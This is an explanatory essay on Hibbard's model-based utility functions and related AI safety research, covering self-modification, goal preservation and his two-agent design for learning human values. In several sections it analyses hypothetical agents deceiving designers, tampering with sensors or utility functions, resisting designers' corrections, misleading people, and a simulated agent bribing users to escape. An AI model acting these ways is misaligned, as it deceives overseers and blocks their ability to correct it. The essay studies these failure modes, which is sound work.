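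Designers might try to train the matching by asking the agent about John Smith's health and correcting its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that such training can't guarantee success if it depends only on agents' behavior and doesn't favor any among equally capable ones. This holds even if the people judging the answers make no mistakes during training, as long as something could fool them later. Training may then produce an agent that gives the answers its judges would believe instead of reporting its own beliefs, because both kinds of agent answer identically until something fools the judges.

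If Hibbard's agent learned its specification this way, it might match "John Smith is healthy" to "the designers would conclude that John Smith is healthy", and could then raise its utility by deceiving them. This is Yudkowsky's problem of unlabeled items again. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the model from the inside, as Hibbard's matching would have to. But Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and a learned model may not use people's variables at all.

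### What if the model changes its categories?

A match can also stop working when the agent learns more. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a better, quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so it no longer knows how to apply its goal.

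AIXI doesn't have this problem because its utility depends only on its inputs, whose format stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may manipulate. Hibbard's utility function removes the motive for self-delusion that a utility function based on observations creates, but it may lose its meaning when the model changes. De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute, released his paper in May 2011, and Hibbard's paper, submitted a few months later, doesn't cite it.

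De Blanc tested a remedy on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's program searched for translations in both directions between the old and new positions, so that each model could predict the other's moves and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, each end matched its old counterpart, and the center of the new corridor corresponded about equally to the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

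Hibbard's specifications offer another remedy, because the agent can match them to its model again whenever the model changes. Hibbard expected these matches to change as the agent kept learning. In the corridor, "the right end" would pick out the correct position in both models, but "the fourth position from the left" would pick out the wrong one in the new model. Designers who believed there were only four positions would think both descriptions meant the same position.

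A LessWrong article on *ontology identification* discusses a more difficult case, a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others, and they let it consider only models in which everything is made of classical atoms. When the machine observes quantum effects, its best explanation is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating them. It then tries to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation.

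According to the article, dynamic Bayesian networks, the kind of model Hibbard used, are a partial help. They represent causes, so designers can look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But a network might represent the world by simulating another program that the designers can't interpret. The machine could ask its programmers when it was unsure, but its definition of a programmer might have failed for the same reason. The problem could also arise long before any discovery in physics, as soon as the machine found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

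In some cases a new model is certain to contain the old variable in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two models that predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It divides the observations into two parts and assumes that each model's hidden variables account for every connection between the parts. A variable in one model is then guaranteed to be computable from the other model's variables exactly when either part of the observations alone is enough to determine it. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any large enough portion of the gas. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

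The hidden variable in Hibbard's first example passes this test. An agent that keeps watching sees each value of r twice, first as the previous value of s and then as the next value of v, and either observation is enough to determine r. Any model that predicts these observations and explains why they agree must therefore contain r in some form. Human happiness fits the test much less well, because a person's face, words and behavior often disagree. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes Wentworth and Lorell's conditions as a first answer to whether equally good models must translate into each other.

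### What if the model is wrong?

Hibbard conceded in his 2013 note that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but he replied that an inaccurate model causes serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

A reward-maximizer also needs a good model, since it could make the same mistake with the pistol. But Hibbard's agent relies on its model both to predict what its actions will do and to decide whether the result is good. A reward-maximizer that chooses a bad plan gets less reward than it expected and can learn from this. If Hibbard's agent has matched "healthy" to the wrong part of its model, it may predict every observation correctly and never discover the error. The agent also uses only the most probable program, so if that program has a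 probability of 51% and another has 49%, it plans as if the first were certain.

The pistol is also an accident, whereas planning selects for some errors. An agent that compares many plans chooses the one its model rates highest, which may be the one its model overrates most. Self-delusion could return this way if the agent has never covered its camera with a picture, because its model might wrongly predict that doing so improves the world. In Hibbard's examples, the agent experiments with the box during training until it understands the effects, but a superintelligent machine could have too many ways of interfering with its sensors to try them all.

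*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this concern. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that would do better in the real world. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly by how well they would do in the real world. This holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

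The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as a difference in probability. Let ε be the largest disagreement about total reward that the designers will accept. The longest safe horizon, in steps, is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon to only 101 steps. Hibbard wanted machines to weight the long term heavily, and that is where small errors in the model do the most damage. The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and many of the disagreements may be too small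 to matter. But it shows that an agent can have a very accurate model, with no mistake as glaring as the one about the pistol, and still prefer the wrong plan.

By 2015 Hibbard had gone beyond his reply about the pistol. He wrote that any learned model is an approximation, because the agent has limited experience and computing power, and that a utility function computed from it only approximates what the designers intended. The agent should therefore keep improving both the model and the utility function. But an agent that maximizes its current, approximate utility might calculate that removing these updates from its own program would increase that utility. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* identifies a similar motive for an agent to preserve its current model, since a better model might store beliefs in a form that the old reward function can't evaluate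 correctly.

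## Would the agent rewrite its own utility function?

An agent would not replace its utility function with an easier one if it judged the replacement by its current function. Suppose an agent's utility depends on John Smith's health, and it considers switching to a utility function that always returns 1. After the switch it would have no reason to look after him, so his health would probably get worse, which is a loss by its current utility function. Hibbard turned this argument into Proposition 4 of his 2012 journal paper. He needed it because an agent with no motive to falsify its observations could still acquire one by changing its goals.

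The informal argument was already familiar. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that nearly all sufficiently powerful AI systems will protect their utility functions. An agent that loves books, for example, should guard against any mutation or malicious suggestion that would make it burn them. Omohundro also described a chess robot that keeps an internal count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can raise the count without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. Hibbard's model-based utility functions follow the same principle, but Omohundro didn't explain in the talk how a robot that knows the world only through its sensors could have such a goal.

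### Policies that choose their successors

In Hibbard's version, a policy π takes the history h and returns both an action a′ and a policy π′ that will choose the next action. An agent that leaves itself alone names its current policy as its own successor. An agent that rewrites its utility function names a policy that pursues something else. Two equations define the value of a policy:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′), where π chooses a′ and π′ after h

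v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × v(π, hao)

The same function u appears at every step, even when a successor with other goals is in charge. The agent therefore uses the successor's goals to predict the successor's actions, but judges the results by its own present goals. Hibbard's agent follows the policy π\*, which always chooses the action and successor with the highest value. If several choices tie and one of them keeps π\*, the agent keeps π\*.

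Suppose that John Smith is healthy with probability 0.9 at each future step if the agent keeps its policy, and with probability 0.6 if it switches to the utility function that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, the discount factors 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 10, so the two policies are worth:

- **Keep the present policy:** 0.9 × 10 = 9
- **Switch to the easy goal:** 0.6 × 10 = 6

The successor would value its own future at 1 × 10 = 10, but the agent doesn't use that figure in its calculation, so it keeps its policy.

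Proposition 4 states that π\* always chooses itself as its successor. Hibbard proves it by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history h, π\* chooses the action a′ and a different successor π′.
2. Since π\* changes only for a strict gain, π′ must be worth more after a′ than π\* would be after any action, including a′.
3. Both values are averages over the same possible observations, with the same probabilities. For one average to be higher, there must be at least one observation after which π′ is worth more than π\*.
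4. Call the history at that point h′. Each policy's value there is u(h′) plus γ times the value of what it chooses next. Since u(h′) and γ are the same for both, π′ must choose a more valuable action and successor than π\* does.
5. But by definition π\* chooses the most valuable action and successor after every history, so this is impossible.

In other words, whatever a better successor would do at the next step, π\* would do anyway.

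Hibbard remarks that Proposition 4 isn't specific to model-based utility functions, so it also applies to a reward-maximizer. Such an agent will keep its utility function and go on using the delusion box, because it can raise its reward without changing its goal. Ring and Orseau make the same point in a footnote, saying that a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself, would still use the box. Under Proposition 4, an agent keeps whatever protection against self-delusion its utility function already provides, but doesn't gain any more.

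Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't stop the agent from improving its predictions, even though a new ρ would change its program. He says the agent can't use its existing predictions to evaluate better ones. It has to compare new predictions with its past observations, and the ordinary learning equations already do this.

### When the assumptions fail

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor γ is constant, which he says gives simple recursive expressions for a policy's value. The assumption also keeps the agent from disagreeing with its future self. Suppose instead that an agent gives weight 1 to utility now, 0.5 to utility one step away and 0.45 to utility two steps away. At step 1 it can take a utility of 0.7 or wait until step 2 for 0.9. At step 0, it values waiting at 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and taking the 0.7 at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so it wants to wait. At step 1, however, it values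 waiting at only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it will take the 0.7. At step 0 it can therefore gain by rewriting its discounting so that it will wait. With a constant γ, the relative weight of two future steps never changes, so the agent's preference between them doesn't change either. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximizer breaks this assumption because it counts the next m steps equally and ignores everything later, and that m-step window moves forward as time passes.

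Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. If the environment can read it, the observations may depend on which successor the agent chooses, in which case the two averages in step 3 no longer use the same probabilities. Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents whose programs the environment can read in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the companion to their paper on the delusion box. They introduced the "Simpleton Gambit", a test of whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything except some default action. Suppose a hospital that can inspect the agent's program promises to keep John Smith healthy permanently if the agent disables itself in this way. The agent's present utility function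 values the promise at 1 × 10 = 10 and carrying on at 9, so the agent accepts, and it can no longer help him if the promise is false.

Omohundro mentioned another case, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and showing its opponent the change, because the threat of revenge then becomes believable. The agent's present goals therefore give it a good reason to acquire new ones.

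If the environment can write to an agent's program, the agent may lose its utility function without choosing to. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Hibbard point out that competitors could spy on or hack an agent whose computations run on pieces of its environment. An agent may also become too cautious about protecting its program. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes an agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. If the agent's only goal is to preserve its program, it will stop taking that action once it considers such an environment probable enough, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

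The assumption of no outside access is a serious limitation because every physical machine violates it to some extent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic", meaning they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Hibbard acknowledged that an agent might be unable to stop others from corrupting its implementation.

Hibbard's equations also leave out the resources needed to run the agent, so a fast program is no better than a slow one that chooses the same actions. In a real machine, even storing a utility function takes resources, and Omohundro noted that an agent might delete parts of a large utility function that it didn't expect to use. Hibbard suggested that the agent's environment model should include a model of the agent's own implementation, so that the agent could work out the effects of changing that implementation.

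### Changing only for a strict gain

Hibbard's remaining assumption is that an agent keeps its present policy when a new one would be only equally good. He asks why an agent would bother to change itself for no improvement. The Gödel machine has a similar rule. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. Its initial code contains axioms describing its hardware, its software, its utility function and what the designers know about the environment. The machine searches for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding something better later, so the machine doesn't accept the first small improvement if it would do better to keep searching.

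In a 2009 paper that Hibbard quotes, Schmidhuber concluded that a Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that this is useful "according to the present utility function". This matches Proposition 4, except that it allows for such a proof. For example, a Gödel machine playing against an opponent that could read its code might prove that changing its goals would be useful. Hibbard's assumptions rule this case out.

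The Gödel machine must prove that a change is an improvement before making it, so it is more cautious than Hibbard's agent, which acts on expected value. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and memory for finding proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent will reject obviously good changes if its system for reasoning about its successors is too weak. A system that is too powerful may become inconsistent, and the agent could then approve obviously bad changes.

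Without Hibbard's tie rule, π\* could switch to another policy that was exactly as good by its present utility function. That would be harmless if the agent correctly predicted what its successor would do, but if it predicted wrongly, a disastrous successor may appear just as good as its present policy.

### Which agents keep their goals?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Hutter and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem for an agent that can change its policy or utility function in any way at any step. The paper compares three methods of evaluating the future. The table uses the example of John Smith's health to show how the methods differ.

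| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | present or successor | 9 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | the present one | present | 9 | 9 | may do either |
| Realistic | the present one | successor | 9 | 6 | keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent chooses actions so that it will rate its situation highly at every future step, using whatever utility function it has at that step. Everitt and colleagues imagine one that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function, and sets the function to always return 1. It then has no reason to play chess, and its only aim may be to prevent anyone from changing the function back. They prove that this change is always optimal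 for a hedonistic agent.

The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but plans as though its present policy will stay in charge whatever it does. It therefore rates keeping its policy and switching equally, although switching would reduce the value from 9 to 6. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents are typically of this kind if their designers assumed that actions can't affect the agent itself. Such an agent has no reason to change its goals, but it may damage itself by accident.

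The realistic agent predicts what its successor will do and judges those actions by its current utility function, which is how Hibbard's equations evaluate policies. In the chess example, the agent would see that a player satisfied with every position would win fewer games, so it wouldn't type the command.

Everitt and colleagues nevertheless criticize Proposition 4 because it shows only that one optimal policy avoids self-modification. It would hold for ignorant agents too, since they never see a strict gain from changing, so the tie rule always keeps them as they are. The proposition doesn't show whether an agent is safe because it understands the change or because of the tie rule. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. If the agent chooses a successor, that successor will also act optimally by the original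 utility function in every situation the agent reaches.

They also address a technical problem with letting policies choose policies. The set of all policies that can choose any policy would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. In their model, a policy instead chooses a name, such as the text of a program, and some policies have no name. They prove that an optimal policy still exists and that they can assume it has a name.

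This theorem strengthens the argument for goal preservation, but Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well as measured by their original utility function, since that is what they maximize. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action would modify the agent itself. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, and a realistic agent would avoid the rock only if it could predict the damage. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the program that reports its rewards, because this changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

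Hibbard's reason for refusing addictive drugs also depends on realistic evaluation, which Muehlhauser and Hibbard leave out of their list of conditions for avoiding wireheading. A hedonistic agent could compute its utility from a learned model and still take the drug.

Realistic evaluation also creates problems. Agents need to explore to correct mistaken models of the world, but exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove exploration from its program. It may also stop learning what people value if that learning works by replacing its utility function. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem in principle because its formula stays the same and new evidence changes only the weights. Proposition 4 doesn't apply to Hibbard's later agents, which redefine their utility functions on a schedule. A realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake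 in its goals. If they had accidentally made its utility depend on John Smith's medical records instead of his health, the agent would judge their correction by its effect on the records.

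## How were human values put back into the utility function?

Hibbard put human values back by dividing the machine into two agents. The modeling agent watches people and learns a model of the world that includes them, but its only action is to report the model. The acting agent then takes over and chooses its actions by asking the modeled people to rate the futures those actions would lead to. Hibbard presented this design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* at the AGI-12 conference in Oxford in December 2012. His journal paper earlier that year had shown how a utility function can refer to things in a learned model, but left designers to describe human happiness themselves.

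Nine years after Yudkowsky had wanted to ban Hibbard's architecture, Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute, awarded the paper its $1,000 Turing Prize for work on safe architectures or goals for AGI. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the prize and named Hibbard as one of four new research associates. Only people attending AGI-12 or its companion conference on the impacts of AGI could win, according to the call for papers in the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*. The prize suggests that Hibbard and the institute now agreed on the problem, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had tested his solution.

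### Why not write the values down?

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) collected evidence that people don't know their own values. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then laid the photographs face down, handed each man his choice and asked him to explain it. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Moral judgements are no more reliable, and even the smell of fresh bread affects them.

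A powerful machine would follow a faulty description of human values literally. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest, for example, that a machine told to minimize suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly.

Hibbard accepted that people can't write their values down, so he looked for a way for AI to learn them instead. He drew on automatic translation, where programs that follow rules written by expert linguists had never been very accurate, and programs that learn statistically from large samples of real language did better. He thought statistical learning might also succeed with values because values, like language, have too many special cases for any set of rules.

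Muehlhauser and Helm had rejected the idea of having a machine learn ethics from examples, because they thought it unsafe. They repeated the tank story to argue that the machine might learn the wrong principle, and added that a superintelligence would create situations unlike any of the examples it had learned from. They preferred to give a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wished to have, whereas Hibbard used people's present values.

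The comparison with translation also omits how the machine uses what it has learned. An agent that maximizes learned values may in effect search for the future whose value it most overestimates, whereas nobody searches for the sentence that a translation program gets most wrong.

An AI would have to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but it would be safe only if it already knew them. Hibbard proposed letting the powerful AI learn these values before any AI that powerful could act.

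### How the modeling agent learns without acting

An agent that only watches can't easily learn what its actions would cause, so the history it learns from should include actions. Hibbard assigned these actions to many surrogates, separate AIs of about human intelligence that talk with people and show them things. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each surrogate communicates with one person and never with another surrogate, so that none can develop a model of society as a whole. The modeling agent observes these conversations, people's dealings with each other, and their physical surroundings. It reports its model after a period that its designers choose.

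Hibbard assumes that the surrogates are safe. Safety is easier to arrange for a machine of human intelligence that knows one person than for a superintelligence, but the design needs a great many surrogates. Their limited ability also limits what the model can learn, because the history shows how people respond to machines of human ability, and the acting agent must use it to predict how people would respond to something far more powerful.

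The modeling agent looks for λ(h), the most probable program, which the journal paper gave no certain way to find. Proposition 1 of the prize-winning paper supplies one. It uses programs with a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers, for which a computer can always work out P(h | q). The formula is the earlier one with a heavier penalty for length:

λ(h) = the program q that maximizes P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

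Hibbard used 4 here instead of the earlier 2 because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. With weights of 2^(−n), the programs of each length could have a total weight of 1, so the sum over all lengths could be infinite. With 4^(−n), the total for each length is at most 2^(−n), and these totals add up to no more than 1.

The proof uses a program that lists the observations in h and outputs them in order. If this program is n bits long, its score is 1 × 4^(−n), because it produces h with certainty. Any longer program scores at most a quarter of that, however well it predicts. The best program therefore can't be longer than n bits, and the agent can find it by checking every program up to that length.

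The search is finite but would take too long to be practical. If the table takes 100 bits, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings to check, and each additional bit doubles that number. Hibbard acknowledges that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history.

He also shows that the winner may not be the true program, even after unlimited observation. A world can pass through early states to which it never returns, and if something improbable happened in one of them, a false program can stay ahead permanently. He instead proves the weaker result that the chance of a particular false program winning falls to zero if some statistic of the history, such as how often a certain sequence occurs, settles at different values under that program and the true one.

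### Does the modeling agent have any reason to do harm?

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself, remove threats and gather resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to compute pi destroys humanity to get more computing power. Omohundro called these "basic AI drives" and Bostrom called them "instrumental goals". Hibbard preferred "unintended instrumental actions", because an agent in his framework has no motive besides its utility function and takes resources only if it expects this to raise its utility.

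Hibbard had seen a harmless case in his own Othello program. It played much better after he added a term for the number of legal moves it had minus the number its opponent had. People playing against it often had only one or two legal moves. A more capable machine might limit people's choices in the same way, for instance by not telling them about some of their options. He also expected such machines to keep secrets, mislead people and make affairs too complicated for people to follow. But he didn't want to rule out all instrumental actions, because scientific discovery is one too.

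The change of name matters to a designer, who can look for the cause of any harmful step in the utility function rather than in a hidden drive. Hibbard concluded that if utility increases with people's health and well-being, the agent won't take a step that reduces them. This is true of total health and well-being, but the agent might still harm a few people to benefit many.

Proposition 2 states that the modeling agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. Hibbard reasons as follows:

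1. The agent has no explicit utility function, but its score P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|) serves as one, and its report is its only action.
2. The score depends only on the program and the history, and the history is complete before the agent starts to calculate.
3. Nothing in the report can change the history, so the agent can't raise its score by reporting anything but the best program.
4. The history may reveal what people plan to do with the model, but the agent makes no predictions, so it never considers the effects of its report.

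Hibbard remarked that this may seem obvious but is worth proving, because unintended behavior can be subtle. The argument is sound for the agent he defined, but a real machine couldn't check 10³⁰ programs. Its engineers would have to use some approximate learning method, which the proposition doesn't cover. For example, a learner that plans how to use its own computing time might also plan how to get more.

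Researchers now pursue the same idea as a way of training real systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain its data and answers questions, but has no goals of its own. The paper acknowledges that such a system might still become an agent, either because someone modifies it or because the behavior emerges unintentionally. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the system's training is supposed to prevent this by letting it forecast how an action would change the world without scoring it any better if the change happens.

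This indifference follows from the definition of Hibbard's agent, but it is harder to secure in a trained system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires only that the training method ignore the consequences of predictions, because a predictor will almost certainly not be indifferent when training begins.

Proposition 2 also doesn't show that the reported model is safe to use, because a program can match everything that has happened and still go wrong later. *Embedded Agency* describes the task of finding a program that outputs only 1s. A bad program might output 1s for an extremely long time and then a 0. Hibbard's limit on memory bounds this delay, because a program with 100 bits of memory and no random choices must repeat itself within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. But the program could still output 1s for about 10³⁰ steps before the first 0, and the modeling agent would report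 that program quite accurately.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a stranger version of this problem. The Solomonoff prior weights programs by their length, as AIXI does. Some short programs simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants might deliberately skew the predictions to influence whoever relies on them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* leaves open whether this applies to approximations that a computer could run. It notes that a version restricted to programs of limited length and running time still makes only a limited number of mistakes compared with any good predictor in its range. Hibbard's programs are closer to this restricted version, so deliberate skewing is a weaker objection to his design than the possibility that a program fits the past by luck.

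### How do modeled people rate the future?

The designers give the acting agent a list of the people alive when it starts. To evaluate a possible future, the agent runs the model forward and shows the result to a modeled version of each person on the list. The modeled person can look around and listen for a short time, then rates the future between 0 and 1. The agent models people as they were when it learned the model, so it can't gain by changing their values. According to Hibbard, parents or guardians answer for small children, and anyone who is dead counts as 0.

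The model includes chance, so the same person may give different answers. The agent takes the average over all the runs that produce an answer within a time limit. If a modeled woman answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise doesn't answer in time, her rating is

(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.725

The agent then combines the ratings u₁, u₂, …, u_N of all N people:

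U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_N)] / N

The function f always increases, but more and more slowly (it is concave), so the agent gains more by raising a low rating than by raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular f, but f(x) = log₂(1 + x), which runs from 0 to 1 as x does, fits his description. Raising somebody's rating from 0.2 to 0.4 adds log₂(1.4/1.2) = 0.222 to the sum, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds log₂(1.9/1.7) = 0.160.

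This f protects the worst-off only mildly, because its slope at 0 is just twice its slope at 1. Suppose everybody is at 0.5 and a plan would lower one person to 0 and raise the others to 0.501. That person would lose log₂(1.5), or about 0.585, and each of the others would gain about 0.00096, so the agent would adopt the plan once 609 others benefited. A steeper f would raise this threshold but could not remove it, and the same was true of the extra weight on unhappiness in 2008.

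### Are ratings better than happiness?

In the earlier scheme, a recognizer classified people as happy or unhappy from external signs. A rating comes from the person and can reflect anything that person cares about, including justice or the welfare of strangers. Using ratings also deals with Powell's objection that the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. A person in that state looks happy, but most people shown that future beforehand would rate it low.

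Ratings also reduce the journal paper's matching problem. The agent doesn't need to find happiness inside its model, because it talks to the modeled people through the same channel that the surrogates used with the real ones. The conversation format stays the same when the agent adopts a new model, so a discovery in physics wouldn't make the utility function meaningless. Hibbard stresses that nobody has to understand how the model produces its answers.

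Part of the old problem remains, because people can rate only what they see and hear. In 2003 Yudkowsky had worried about mannequins that looked like happy people. A modeled person on a short visit to the future might mistake such mannequins for real people and rate the scene highly. Hibbard admits that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, but he expects them as a group to give visible catastrophes low ratings. But an agent that searches for highly rated futures is especially likely to find one with a catastrophe that people can't see.

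Hibbard also hoped that averaging over many people would filter out their inconsistencies. Averaging works for random errors but not for mistakes that most people share. Asking for ratings instead of reasons avoids the invented explanations in the photograph experiment. But if the men didn't notice that they were holding the face they had rejected, their ratings may not be very stable either.

There is no accepted way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. As a substitute, Hibbard relies on limiting each person's ratings to between 0 and 1, which he likens to "one person, one vote." The analogy is weak because people can use different amounts of the scale. If a moderate rates two outcomes 0.5 and 0.6 and a fanatic rates them 1 and 0, a plain average gives the fanatic as much influence as ten moderates.

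### The appeal to Rawls

The prize-winning paper justifies the concave function in one sentence, as a way to help those who need it most. In the book, Hibbard connects it to John Rawls, whose rule of helping the worst off he had adopted in 2005 and then dropped. He first writes this rule as a formula:

U = the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, u_N

Hibbard rejects using the lowest rating as the measure, partly for the old reason that one inconsolable person would take up all the agent's efforts, and partly because it handles deaths badly. If the dead count as 0, the lowest rating is 0 after the first death, and the agent can never improve it. If the dead are left out, the agent can raise the lowest rating by letting the least satisfied person die. With the concave average, a death lowers the total, but the agent can still raise it by helping everybody else.

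Hibbard calls the result a compromise between Rawls and a plain average, and compares it to progressive taxation. It is much closer to the average, since the concave function still lets large enough gains to others outweigh harm to the worst off. Philosophers would call it a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

### Does the design rule out human extinction?

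Hibbard could not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behavior, but he concluded that "no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction." He reasoned that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the agent's utility function does too, and the agent acts to increase its utility.

The claim is convincing for Bostrom's example of a machine that destroys humanity to get more computing power for calculating pi. An agent with this utility function wouldn't do that, because nothing it could do with the power afterwards would have any value.

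But a low value for extinction doesn't stop the agent from risking it. Suppose a cautious plan gives a utility of 0.6 at every future step, while a bold plan gives 0.9 with probability 0.8 and kills everybody with probability 0.2. The bold plan is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the agent chooses it, and it would accept any risk below one third. Because ratings can't go below 0, people also can't express that extinction is far worse than a bad life. A future where everyone is miserable could score almost as low as extinction, and the agent would then have little reason to prefer survival.

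Discounting weakens the claim further. Even with a γ of 0.99 per year, extinction 500 years from now has less than 1% of the weight it would have today. The agent could also cause extinction by mistake, if its model wrongly predicted an action's effects. Hibbard's argument does establish that the agent won't choose a plan it expects to end in extinction soon if it has a clearly better one.

Hibbard extended the claim to any action that a large majority would abhor. The broader claim is less secure, because the agent adds up ratings rather than counting votes. If 90% of people rate a plan 0.4 and the alternative 0.5, while the other 10% rate the plan 1 and the alternative 0, the plan has the higher plain average, 0.46 to 0.45.

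### Simulating a design before building it

At the same conference, Hibbard proposed in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) that designers first try out an AI in simulation. The modeling agent would learn a model of the real world, and a proposed agent would then act inside that model until a fixed end time. Designers would explore the results with software that combines Google Earth with Hibbard's own Vis5D. They would compare many runs side by side, as with weather forecasts, and could calculate statistics on people's future health, wealth and intelligence.

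The simulations needn't predict the future accurately, since their purpose is to reveal what the agent would try to bring about. This answers Yudkowsky's objection about testing a machine while it is weak. Designers could give the simulated machine great power immediately and see the smiley faces before anyone built the real one.

The tested agent might work out that it is in a simulation. It could then leave a message offering to work for its users in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favor. Hibbard takes three precautions:

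- The agent's utility depends only on the simulated world.
- Its utility is 0 at every step after the end time.
- Nobody looks at a simulation until it has finished, when a bribe can no longer do the agent any good.

The cutoff distorts the agent's behavior near the end, when it has no reason to save anything for later, so designers must set the end time well beyond the period they care about. Hibbard didn't claim to have settled these issues. He thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to let the agent act in the real world on their behalf.

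The method can expose a bad utility function, but not a bad model. The tested agent plans with the same model that generates its simulated world, so its predictions there are as accurate as possible. If the model wrongly represents a poison as harmless, the agent will use it and the simulated people will stay healthy.

### How close is this to Stuart Russell's proposal?

In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under human control. That October, in an online note titled *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that his own paper had been "largely forgotten" and that he took Russell's agreement as a form of vindication. He compared the paper with the book's three principles, which Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The table lists each principle beside what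 Hibbard offered for it.

| Russell's principle | Hibbard's counterpart |
|---|---|
| The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. | The acting agent maximizes the combined ratings of modeled people. |
| At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are. | The modeling agent knows nothing about them until it has learned a model. |
| Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them. | The modeling agent learns from interactions with people. |

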